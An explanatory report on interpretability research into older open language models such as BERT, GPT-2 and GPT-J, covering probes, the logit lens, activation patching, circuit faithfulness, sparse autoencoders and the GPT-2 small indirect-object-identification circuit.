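# What interpretability research has found inside older, smaller language models since their release

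## What was known about early language models when they were released?

A language model is a neural network that estimates which piece of text belongs in a given place, usually the next place in a sequence. What it computes depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same after release. Between 2018 and 2021, Google released BERT, OpenAI released GPT-2, and the volunteer collective EleutherAI released GPT-J, all of which anyone could download and run. The developers published test scores and described each network's design, but said little about how the trained network reached its answers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have since described specific computations in these models and in Meta's later Llama models, sometimes years after the weights became public. For example, they identified the group of components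 that GPT-2 small uses to work out which of two names should come next. How much such a finding adds depends on what people knew when the model was released, and the release documents are the best record of that.

### The parts of a transformer

All three models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. For example, GPT-2 small, the smallest version, has 124 million weights in 12 layers.

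Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues built GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens by starting from the 256 possible bytes and merging sequences that often occur together, so a common word gets its own token and a rare one splits into several. One table holds a vector of 768 numbers for each token, and another holds a vector for each of the 1,024 positions that the model can process at once. The model adds the token's vector to the position's vector to get the starting vector at each position.

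That starting vector begins the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 small, it is 768 numbers wide at every layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, or MLP, and each block computes a vector from the stream and adds it back in. A rescaling step before each block keeps the numbers in a steady range. The values computed while the model processes a text are its activations, which differ from text to text, while the weights stay the same.

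Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each layer, 144 in all, and each has four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O. Write xᵢ for the stream at the current position and xⱼ for the stream at position j, which may be any position up to and including i. The head first computes a score for every such j:

score = (xᵢQ) · (xⱼK) / 8

The 8 is the square root of 64, the head's internal width. The head then converts the scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to one, and adds this vector to the stream at position i:

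Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼVO)

Q and K therefore determine where the head reads from, while V and O determine what it carries over and in what form.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It consists of MLP neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream and its own vector of input weights, then passes the result through a function that pushes negative values towards zero. This gives the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by the activation and adds it to the residual stream. Some researchers compare this to a memory lookup, in which the input weights detect a pattern and the output vector is what the neuron contributes when the pattern is present.

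After the twelfth layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get 50,257 logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, which a final formula turns into probabilities. Because every block adds to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues write the logits as a sum, with one term for the starting vector, one for each attention head and one for each feed-forward block. In GPT-2 this holds if the scale of the final normalisation is treated as a constant. Researchers can use the sum to measure how much a single head directly raised the score of a single token. No single term shows the indirect effect a head can have by changing the input to later layers.

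### What the developers reported

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented a model that reads a passage in both directions at once. In training, they picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and had the model predict the originals. The model also had to judge whether one sentence had really followed another. The base version has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, a width of 768 and 110 million weights, a size they chose to match OpenAI's first GPT model. They referred readers to earlier work for a description of the architecture. BERT set new records on eleven language tasks.

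For the "ablation studies" in the BERT paper, Devlin and colleagues trained new models without one of the training exercises, or with fewer layers, and compared the scores. In interpretability research, ablation means removing a component's contribution from a finished model, or replacing it with an average. Another experiment in the paper came closer to studying the model's interior. They took activations from the base model, left its weights unchanged, and used the activations as input to a separate network that finds names of people, places and organisations. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the starting vectors gave 91.0, the last layer 94.9, the second-to-last layer 95.6, and the last four layers together 96.1. So information useful for recognising names builds up through the layers and is slightly easier to use in the second-to-last layer than in the last. They did not discuss how BERT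 builds up this information.

GPT-2 followed on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next token on 40 gigabytes of web text, and Radford and colleagues reported that it beat the previous best results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without further training. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was publishing only the smallest version at first because of concern about misuse, such as fake news articles. It released the others in stages. The exact date of the August release comes from a dated copy of OpenAI's follow-up post, *GPT-2* (2019), and the date of the last release comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019).

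| Release | Weights | As first printed | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | 117 million | 12 | 768 |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 345 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| 20 August 2019 | 774 million | 762 million | 36 | 1,280 |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1,542 million | 48 | 1,600 |

The two columns of sizes differ because OpenAI originally miscounted the parameters, an error it later acknowledged in a note alongside the code. In older papers, "GPT-2 117M" refers to the 124-million-parameter model.

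Radford and colleagues made a few remarks about how GPT-2 arrives at answers. On a reading test, they noticed that it often seemed to use "simple retrieval based heuristics", such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document. On another test, which asks for the last word of a passage, most of its errors were words that could continue the sentence but not end it, and they concluded that the model was not using the fact that the word had to be the last. They inferred both points from the model's outputs and did not identify the components responsible. They were familiar with the idea of looking inside a network, and cited a 2015 study of an older kind of network in which Karpathy and colleagues had found units that tracked line length and quotation marks. In the caveats it published with the code, OpenAI acknowledged that the models' "robustness and worst case behaviors are not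 well-understood".

GPT-J came out in early June 2021. It is much larger, with about six billion weights, 28 layers of 16 heads and a width of 4,096, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B*. Komatsuzaki, who planned the project and wrote the release post, described two changes to the architecture, one in how the network represents position and one that runs the attention and feed-forward blocks side by side. Its benchmark results were close to those of a GPT-3 model of similar size; on the last-word test, the card lists 69.7% for GPT-J and 70.3% for GPT-3. The post's samples include eight short arithmetic problems, such as −0.5 − 1039, and Komatsuzaki wrote that the model did addition and subtraction "perfectly in this setting". The post does not explain how the network gets the digits right. The card mentions that GPT-J learns "an inner representation of the English language"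 but does not describe that representation.

### Public weights, unknown computation

A developer can publish every number in a language model and still be unable to explain how the model works, because nobody writes the procedure it follows. Programmers write code that multiplies matrices and code that repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the predictions a little better. These adjustments produced the procedure GPT-2 uses to answer a question. Anyone who has the file of weights can repeat each multiplication exactly, but the file doesn't include a shorter description of the calculation that shows which components matter for a task and what they pass to one another.

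The numbers are also unlabeled. Ferrando and colleagues give the example of a network that applies two matrices in a row. One can rotate the vectors that pass between them in any way, build the reverse rotation into the second matrix, and get exactly the same output. The individual coordinates in the middle therefore have no special meaning, and much the same is true of the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. A neuron is a more promising place to look because its curve acts on one number at a time, so rotating the vectors before they reach it would generally change the output. Researchers have disagreed, though, about how readable single neurons are.

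Scale is another difficulty. Ferrando and colleagues count four routes from an input token to the output in a simplified model with two attention layers of one head each, because a signal can pass through or skip each layer. Counted the same way, GPT-2 small's 24 blocks give 2²⁴ routes, or nearly 17 million, even before separating the heads within a block. Most of these routes presumably matter little for any given sentence, but the weights are not labeled to show which ones do matter.

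Researchers who study a model's internals need the model itself. A company that sells access through a web interface returns text, and perhaps some probabilities, but keeps the activations on its servers. This was the case with GPT-3 in 2020, and EleutherAI gave it as one of its reasons for building open models. Its essay *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which Clark (2021) recommended alongside GPT-J in *Import AI 253*, argues that access to the underlying model is "critical for work on model interpretability" and that researchers with little money should have it too. An earlier OpenAI report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), lists the scientific analysis of a model's activations among the uses of systems like GPT-2.

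Small models were also convenient because an ordinary computer can run them thousands of times with one component altered each time. For about three months in 2019, the 124-million-parameter model, GPT-2 small, was also the only GPT-2 that the public could get. In the early notes to the code, OpenAI recommended it for research that "could also apply to larger models". Researchers kept using it afterwards, partly out of habit and partly because a team that studies the same weights as everyone else can check earlier results and build on them. The *'GPT-2' directory*, a bibliography by the writer Gwern, lists work on the model from every year between 2019 and 2025. Riemenschneider (2024), in *GPT-2 small*, was still using it to teach interpretability at Heidelberg University in November 2024, when it was nearly six years old and far behind the models of the day.

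### When a finding counts as a hidden process

In this report, a hidden process is a computation that a model's released weights perform but that its output does not show and its release documents did not describe. Researchers who claim to have revealed one must show that it is in the released weights, that the model uses it, that it was undocumented at release, and that the evidence holds up after controlling for artefacts, which are patterns produced by the research tool itself.

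Most of BERT's published scores come from versions that Devlin and colleagues had trained further on each task, which changed all the weights. A mechanism that researchers find in one of those versions may therefore be a product of the extra training and absent from the released weights. A mechanism found in a model retrained from scratch with the same recipe may also be absent from them.

The name-finding experiment with BERT shows that a second network can extract information about names from BERT's activations, but not whether BERT uses that information when it predicts a hidden word. To find out, researchers have to remove a component or alter an activation and see whether the output changes as it should if the proposed mechanism is right.

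The test of documentation relies on papers, posts and model cards, whose dates need to be checked. GPT-J's card now mentions ChatGPT, which came out more than a year after GPT-J, so at least some of the card's wording was added after the release. An observation about a model's behaviour does not count as a description of the process behind it. For example, Radford and colleagues had noticed that GPT-2 tends to answer "who" questions with a name from the text, but an account of the attention heads that find and copy the name would still be new. The test cannot detect whether a developer knew more than it published.

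Researchers need controls for artefacts because an interpretability tool can show a clear pattern even where there is no real structure. Attention weights are the classic example. An attention head may give an earlier token a large weight, which looks like strong influence on a diagram, but the vector it moves from that token may be so short that it hardly changes the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers generally came to regard raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations. The usual safeguard is to compare results with those from something that should show no structure. For example, Riemenschneider trained simple classifiers to recognise grammatical subjects from the activations at each layer of GPT-2 small, and plotted a random baseline next to the results.

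"Unknown at release" can mean several things. Some processes had never been observed. For example, a component that acts only after another one fails leaves no trace in ordinary output, so no one would have thought to ask about it. Other processes had visible effects that no one could explain, such as GPT-J's ability to add numbers. Others had been explained incorrectly, as when a reader took an attention diagram for an account of the model's reasoning. A discovery adds a new fact in the first case, explains a known behavior in the second, and corrects a mistake in the third.

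A hidden process also differs from an ability that a new prompt brings out. When Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after a news article, GPT-2 produced a rough summary. Without those characters, its average score on a standard measure of summaries fell from 21.4 to 15.0. People have kept finding such prompts for old models. These prompts show that a model can do something it had not been seen to do, but they do not show which computation produces the new behaviour.

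Nothing in the release documents of BERT, GPT-2 or GPT-J suggests that their developers knew of the mechanisms later found inside them, and developers cannot deliberately conceal a mechanism they don't know about. OpenAI did withhold some things in February 2019, including the larger GPT-2 models and the training data, but it announced this and gave its reasons. Saying that a model itself concealed a mechanism would be a much stronger claim, because it would require a computation that works to mislead people about what the model is doing. The fact that a process went unnoticed for years is not evidence of such a computation.

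## How do researchers find a process inside a finished model?

Researchers study a finished model by reading its activations or changing them. In practice they do both, reading activations to decide where to look and changing them to test whether the model uses what they found there.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probes as one of the most common ways to analyse language models. To build a probe for parts of speech, researchers run the model on sentences whose words are already labelled "noun", "verb" and so on. They save the activation at each word, train the classifier to predict the label from it, and test the classifier on new sentences. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) used probes for eight kinds of label, including parts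 of speech and whether two phrases refer to the same thing. It kept BERT's weights frozen while the probes were trained, so that training could not change BERT's activations to suit the task.

If a probe is accurate, the activations may contain the property, or the probe may have learned the task by memorising words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured the memorising by giving every word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so that "cat" might always have tag 17. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang subtracted the accuracy on random tags from the accuracy on real ones and called the difference selectivity.

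They tried this on ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Judged only by their scores on real tags, the two probes would seem equally informative. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second layer were more selective. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe.

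Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in BERT by deleting the information. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed from the activations the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output step and counted how often it still produced the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

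| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT's word accuracy before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe for phrase starts was far more accurate than guessing, which would score 59%. But when Elazar and colleagues removed that information from BERT's last layer and hid the target words, as in BERT's training, its accuracy at predicting those words fell by less than one percentage point. BERT may still use phrase starts in earlier layers, which this experiment did not alter. Across the six properties they studied, a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property reduced BERT's accuracy.

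### The logit lens

Researchers have to choose a probe's labels in advance. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels because it uses the model's own output step. Write h for the residual stream after a middle layer, Norm for the final rescaling, and U for the matrix that turns the last vector into logits. Then:

final logits = Norm(h + everything the later layers add) U

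logit lens = Norm(h) U

The lens therefore gives the scores that the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

In GPT-2, the resulting guesses moved fairly steadily towards the final answer. The early layers mostly gave wrong words, though often sensible ones, and by the middle layers the final answer was usually among the top candidates. OpenAI's release documents had not described predictions forming in this way. In one test, however, a passage repeated an earlier phrase containing the rare word "plasma", and GPT-2 correctly predicted the word, but the lens showed it as the top guess only in the last few layers. GPT-2 must have carried the information that far in a form the lens could not decode.

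Nothing guarantees that the lens will work, since a model can rotate its middle-layer vectors without changing its output. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it did poorly on several other models, including GPT-Neo, an EleutherAI model that came out before GPT-J. They proposed a "tuned lens", which corrects each layer's vector before applying the output step:

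tuned lens = Norm(Ah + b) U

Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens's matrix A and vector b separately for each layer, so that the lens's prediction came as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. Because the target is the model's prediction and not the correct answer, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts missing from the model. They also deleted the directions that most affected the lens's output, and this tended to affect the model's output too. The more recent Jacobian lens interprets a layer by its average effect on the tokens the model produces now or later.

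### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or an average, is the simplest way to test whether the component matters. Later layers may depend on the component's usual output even when it carries no information about the text, so zero is an arbitrary choice and researchers often prefer an average. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name, used averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The average keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a component is passing on a name, but removes the information about which name it is.

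Ablation can show that the model needs a component, but it reveals little about what the component does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. To continue with "Rome", a model has to recognise that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component that handles any of these can prevent the correct answer. A null result is also hard to interpret because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one, an effect researchers call self-repair.

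Activation patching narrows the question by copying an activation from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

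They measure the result with the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose that it is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 2 on the patched run. The share that the patch restores is:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

Most of the difference between the two answers can therefore pass through this one component. Researchers repeat the third run for every head and feed-forward block to map where the model handles the difference between the prompts.

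The map covers only the difference between the two prompts. Both are in English and ask for a location, so a component that detects English or signals that the answer should be a place name will not show up. To find those components, researchers need other pairs of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using an Italian version of the sentence to locate where the model represents the language, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" to find what determines which fact it recalls. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the landmark with adding random noise to it, and found that the method of corruption also affects the results.

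The score can also be misleading. In the example, a patch that only removed the model's preference for "Rome" would move the logit difference from −1 to 0, which counts as 25% restoration, without making "Paris" any more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer's logit separately. They still prefer logit differences to probabilities, because the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

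Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together by raising the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's activation brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting either the head or the neuron in the clean run destroys the answer. Restoring an activation thus tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. The head is necessary but not sufficient, so a researcher who only restored activations would have missed it.

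An ordinary patch affects every later component, so it cannot show which of them passed the effect on. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to show this. They run the model on the original sentence but give one chosen component a head's output from an altered sentence. The other attention heads still receive that head's original output. If the answer changes, the chosen component depends on that head's output. They started with the heads that directly affect the logits, then looked for the heads that affect those, working backwards through the model.

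### Circuits and faithfulness

Patching one component at a time identifies components that may contribute to a behaviour. To test whether these components together account for it, researchers treat them as a circuit. They run the model on a clean prompt and replace the activations of everything outside the circuit with averages or with activations from a corrupted prompt. If the circuit is right, the model should still do the task about as well as before. Faithfulness is the circuit's score divided by the full model's score. On the name task, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and Wang and colleagues' circuit had 3.10, so its faithfulness was 87%.

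The simple ratio works well if a model with everything ablated would score zero. When it would not, researchers subtract that baseline from both scores, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, do in their benchmark for interpretability methods:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

If the full model scores 3, the circuit 2 and the fully ablated model −1, the simple ratio of the circuit's score to the full model's is 67%, but it is 75% if both scores are measured from the ablated model's score. Percentages from different papers may therefore not be comparable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that even small changes in the ablation method often change the score considerably.

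A circuit can also score above 100%. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit from the small model Pythia-70m scored 348%. This can happen when a circuit includes components that favour the right answer and leaves out those that work against it. Such a circuit is a poor description of the model because it does the task better than the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two measures, each calculated across circuits of many sizes. One is better for circuits that do the task well, and the other is worse for circuits that perform either above or below the model.

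A circuit can also be faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who found only one would measure perfect faithfulness. To detect the other, researchers remove the same components from the proposed circuit and from the full model, then compare the scores. If the circuit fails but the model still produces the answer, the researchers have missed something in the model.

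### Automated circuit search

Every head and feed-forward block in GPT-2 small can send information to all the later ones. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections between the model's components, and testing these by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) observed that researchers had been following the same routine: choose a behaviour and a way to score it, decide what to count as a component, then patch repeatedly to discard whatever is unnecessary. The paper automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC.

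ACDC starts with the whole network and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it takes the incoming connections one at a time and replaces the value each one carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones. If the replacement increases that distance by less than a threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit, which is smaller when the threshold is higher.

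Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits already found by hand. One of them completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections, all of which the earlier researchers had also found, and these covered all five types of component in the known circuit. ACDC was less reliable in other tests. Its results depended heavily on the threshold, the scoring method and the corrupted prompts, and it tended to miss heads that lower the score of the right answer. The circuits found by hand may also contain mistakes, which makes them an imperfect standard for judging ACDC.

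ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how quickly the score changes when an activation changes slightly. For each connection, it multiplies the difference between the corrupted and clean activations by the gradient:

estimated effect = (corrupted − clean) · gradient

This takes two runs of the model and one backward pass to compute the gradients, however many connections there are. The estimate fails if the score is flat near the clean prompt but changes further away. Hanna and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the gradient at five points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Their circuits were at least as faithful as those from the original method on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They also found that a circuit can share most of its components with a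 known one and still be unfaithful. In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, the best methods for finding circuits were gradient-based methods like these and methods that train an on-off switch for each connection.

### Sparse autoencoders

A circuit of heads and feed-forward blocks shows where a computation happens, but a single block has thousands of neurons and may do many unrelated things. A single neuron can also respond to unrelated inputs, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, in a small model trained for the study. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping the features.

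A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the overlapping features. It takes an activation vector x and computes a strength fᵢ for each of a large number of features, setting negative values to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a sum:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a fixed vector, and dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce this quantity, averaged over many activations:

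loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared term is the reconstruction error, which is small when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which pushes the autoencoder to explain each activation with a few features. λ sets the balance between them. Every dᵢ has length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. The language model's weights do not change.

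Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one set of 4,096 features closely. To interpret a feature, they looked at the texts in which it was active and at its effect on the model's output. The autoencoders' training doesn't use that effect, so it is an independent check on what a feature seems to mean.

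A good reconstruction does not prove that the model uses these features. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". Researchers therefore need to run the same causal tests on a feature as on an attention head or a neuron. When Mueller and colleagues ran such tests, autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons at isolating the variables a task depends on.

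### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the model, but it does not show how the model computed it. A transcoder has almost the same design and a different target. It receives the input to a feed-forward block and learns to predict the block's output, again using only a few features at a time:

loss = |block's output − predicted output|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

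Each transcoder feature has one vector that determines what it responds to in the residual stream and another that it adds back. It therefore stands for a step in the computation, with an input and an output. If feature s in an early layer has strength fₛ and output vector dₛ, and feature t in a later layer has input vector eₜ, then the direct effect of s on t at the same token position, with the normalisation scale held fixed, is:

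fₛ (dₛ · eₜ)

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, how the input tokens affect features, how those features affect later ones, and how the last features affect the logits. To build one, researchers replace the feed-forward blocks with transcoders, keep the attention weights from the original run, and add error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. They then delete the weak links and group similar features to make the graph readable.

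The resulting graph is a hypothesis about one prompt. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph does not explain why a head read from one token and not another. It also describes the substitute network, which may compute the same answer differently from the original model. Researchers test the hypothesis by suppressing or strengthening a feature in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

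### AI agents

ACDC automated the search for connections, but people still had to choose the behaviour, write the prompts and work out what each component does. Since 2025, researchers have been able to give much of that work to AI agents. An agent can write the code for a patching experiment, run it on every head and use the results to choose the next prompts. Other agents write descriptions of single neurons.

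Running more experiments also produces more false leads. Zhang and Nanda, for example, counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Even if the effects were pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution, that rule would pick out six or seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Researchers can guard against false leads by testing a proposed circuit on examples not used in the search. Mueller and colleagues let researchers upload circuits to be scored on a private test set, which uses names and objects absent from their public data.

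## How does GPT-2 small work out which name comes next?

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small assigns "Mary" a much higher probability than "John" as the next word. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because the person who receives the drink is the sentence's indirect object. In November 2022, three years and nine months after OpenAI released the weights, Wang and colleagues published an account of how GPT-2 small does it. The circuit they described contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Later researchers have used it to test new methods and to look for mistakes in old ones.

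### The prompts and the search

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates, each usable with the two names in either order, and filled them with common English first names, places and objects. Every name, place and object was a single token, so each role always fell at the same position within a template. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit difference (the right name's logit minus the other name's) averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because the sentences can also continue with other words, such as "the".

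For comparison, the researchers used sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no single right answer. They then traced the answer back from the logits using path patching, which replaced outputs inside the model with those from the comparison sentences. At each stage, they examined where the attention heads attend and what they output.

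The search produced seven classes of head. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Reads from | Acts at | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | first "John" | "went" | records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | first "John" | second "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
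| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | "went" | second "John" | gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | second "John" | "to" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "Mary" | "to" | raises the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "Mary" | "to" | lowers the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | mostly the names | "to" | copies names if the name movers are missing |

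### From the second "John" to "Mary"

The first relevant step happens at "went", where the previous-token heads attend to the preceding token, "John", and copy information about it into the residual stream at that position.

At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. The induction heads convey the same position by attending to "went", the word after the first "John". An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which normally helps the model predict that the same token will follow again. In this circuit, the heads' output is instead used as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the pointer is encoded. They tested most of these early heads on repeated sequences of random tokens and found the same attention patterns,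 so the heads are not specialised for names.

At the final word, "to", the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) attend mainly to the second "John", with an average attention weight of 0.51. Their output changes the residual stream at "to", which changes the name movers' queries (the xᵢQ term in the attention score) and lowers the name movers' scores for "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' contribution with its value from three-name sentences, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

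The name movers then attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise its logit. To check that they copy, Wang and colleagues took the stream at a name after the first feed-forward block, multiplied it by the head's V and O matrices, and applied the model's output step. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. A name mover therefore copies whichever name it attends to, and the S-inhibition heads largely determine which name that is.

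They went on to ask what the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers to avoid: the name "John", or the place where "John" first stood. To separate the two, they ran altered sentences and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those into the original. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name but moves its first occurrence to where "Mary" had been. The logit differences came out as follows:

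| Repeated name in the patched signal | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| "John" | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with an average error of 7% of the original score:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and t is 1 for "John", 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary". Position has more than twice the effect of the name. Reversing both makes "John" more likely than "Mary", by almost as large a margin as "Mary" had before, although the input text is unchanged. Lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference as long as the two Johns stayed the same distance apart, which suggests that the heads pass on a relative position, something like "so many tokens back".

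### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The circuit's faithfulness of 87% is weak evidence for it by itself. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers and fewer of the early heads. Its score was within about 0.1 of the full model's, so it would be the better account if faithfulness were the only criterion.

Completeness separates the two. Wang and colleagues measured it for many sets K of the circuit's heads:

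incompleteness = |score of circuit without K − score of model without K|

A complete circuit should stay close to the model whatever K is. The 26-head circuit did so when K was a random selection or a whole class of heads, but the 13-head circuit did not, because it lacks substitutes that the model contains. Wang and colleagues then built K one head at a time, choosing heads to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible, and found large gaps for both circuits. The largest for the 26-head circuit was 3.09, almost as much as the circuit's entire score. One of the sets that produced a large gap consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, a mixture they could not interpret. The model and the circuit behave very differently when damaged in these ways, so the circuit must be missing something that the model can use.

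The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. A head can look useless when others do the same job, so the test removes some of those others before measuring its effect. For example, the circuit scores 0.24 without its four S-inhibition heads, and restoring 8.10 alone raises the score to 1.01. Every head passed, but some only barely. The backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 each raised the score from 0.41 to 0.45. Other criteria give much smaller circuits, and *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) finds that three of the four S-inhibition heads are sufficient by its own measure.

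### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They removed all three known name movers at once, which should have badly hurt the model's performance on the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. A second search, with those three still removed, turned up other heads that were now writing the right name. They classed eight of these as backup heads. Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved like weak name movers, two had attended equally to both names and copied both, one had favoured the first "John", and one had attended to the second "John" and lowered its score.

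Wang and colleagues guessed, without testing it, that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

The following year, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained part of the mechanism. Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to the name more and so copy it more. The signal between the two groups is still unclear. Most backup heads responded about as much when McDougall and colleagues left an obvious candidate, the residual stream direction that raises the logit for "Mary", out of the change in the heads' queries.

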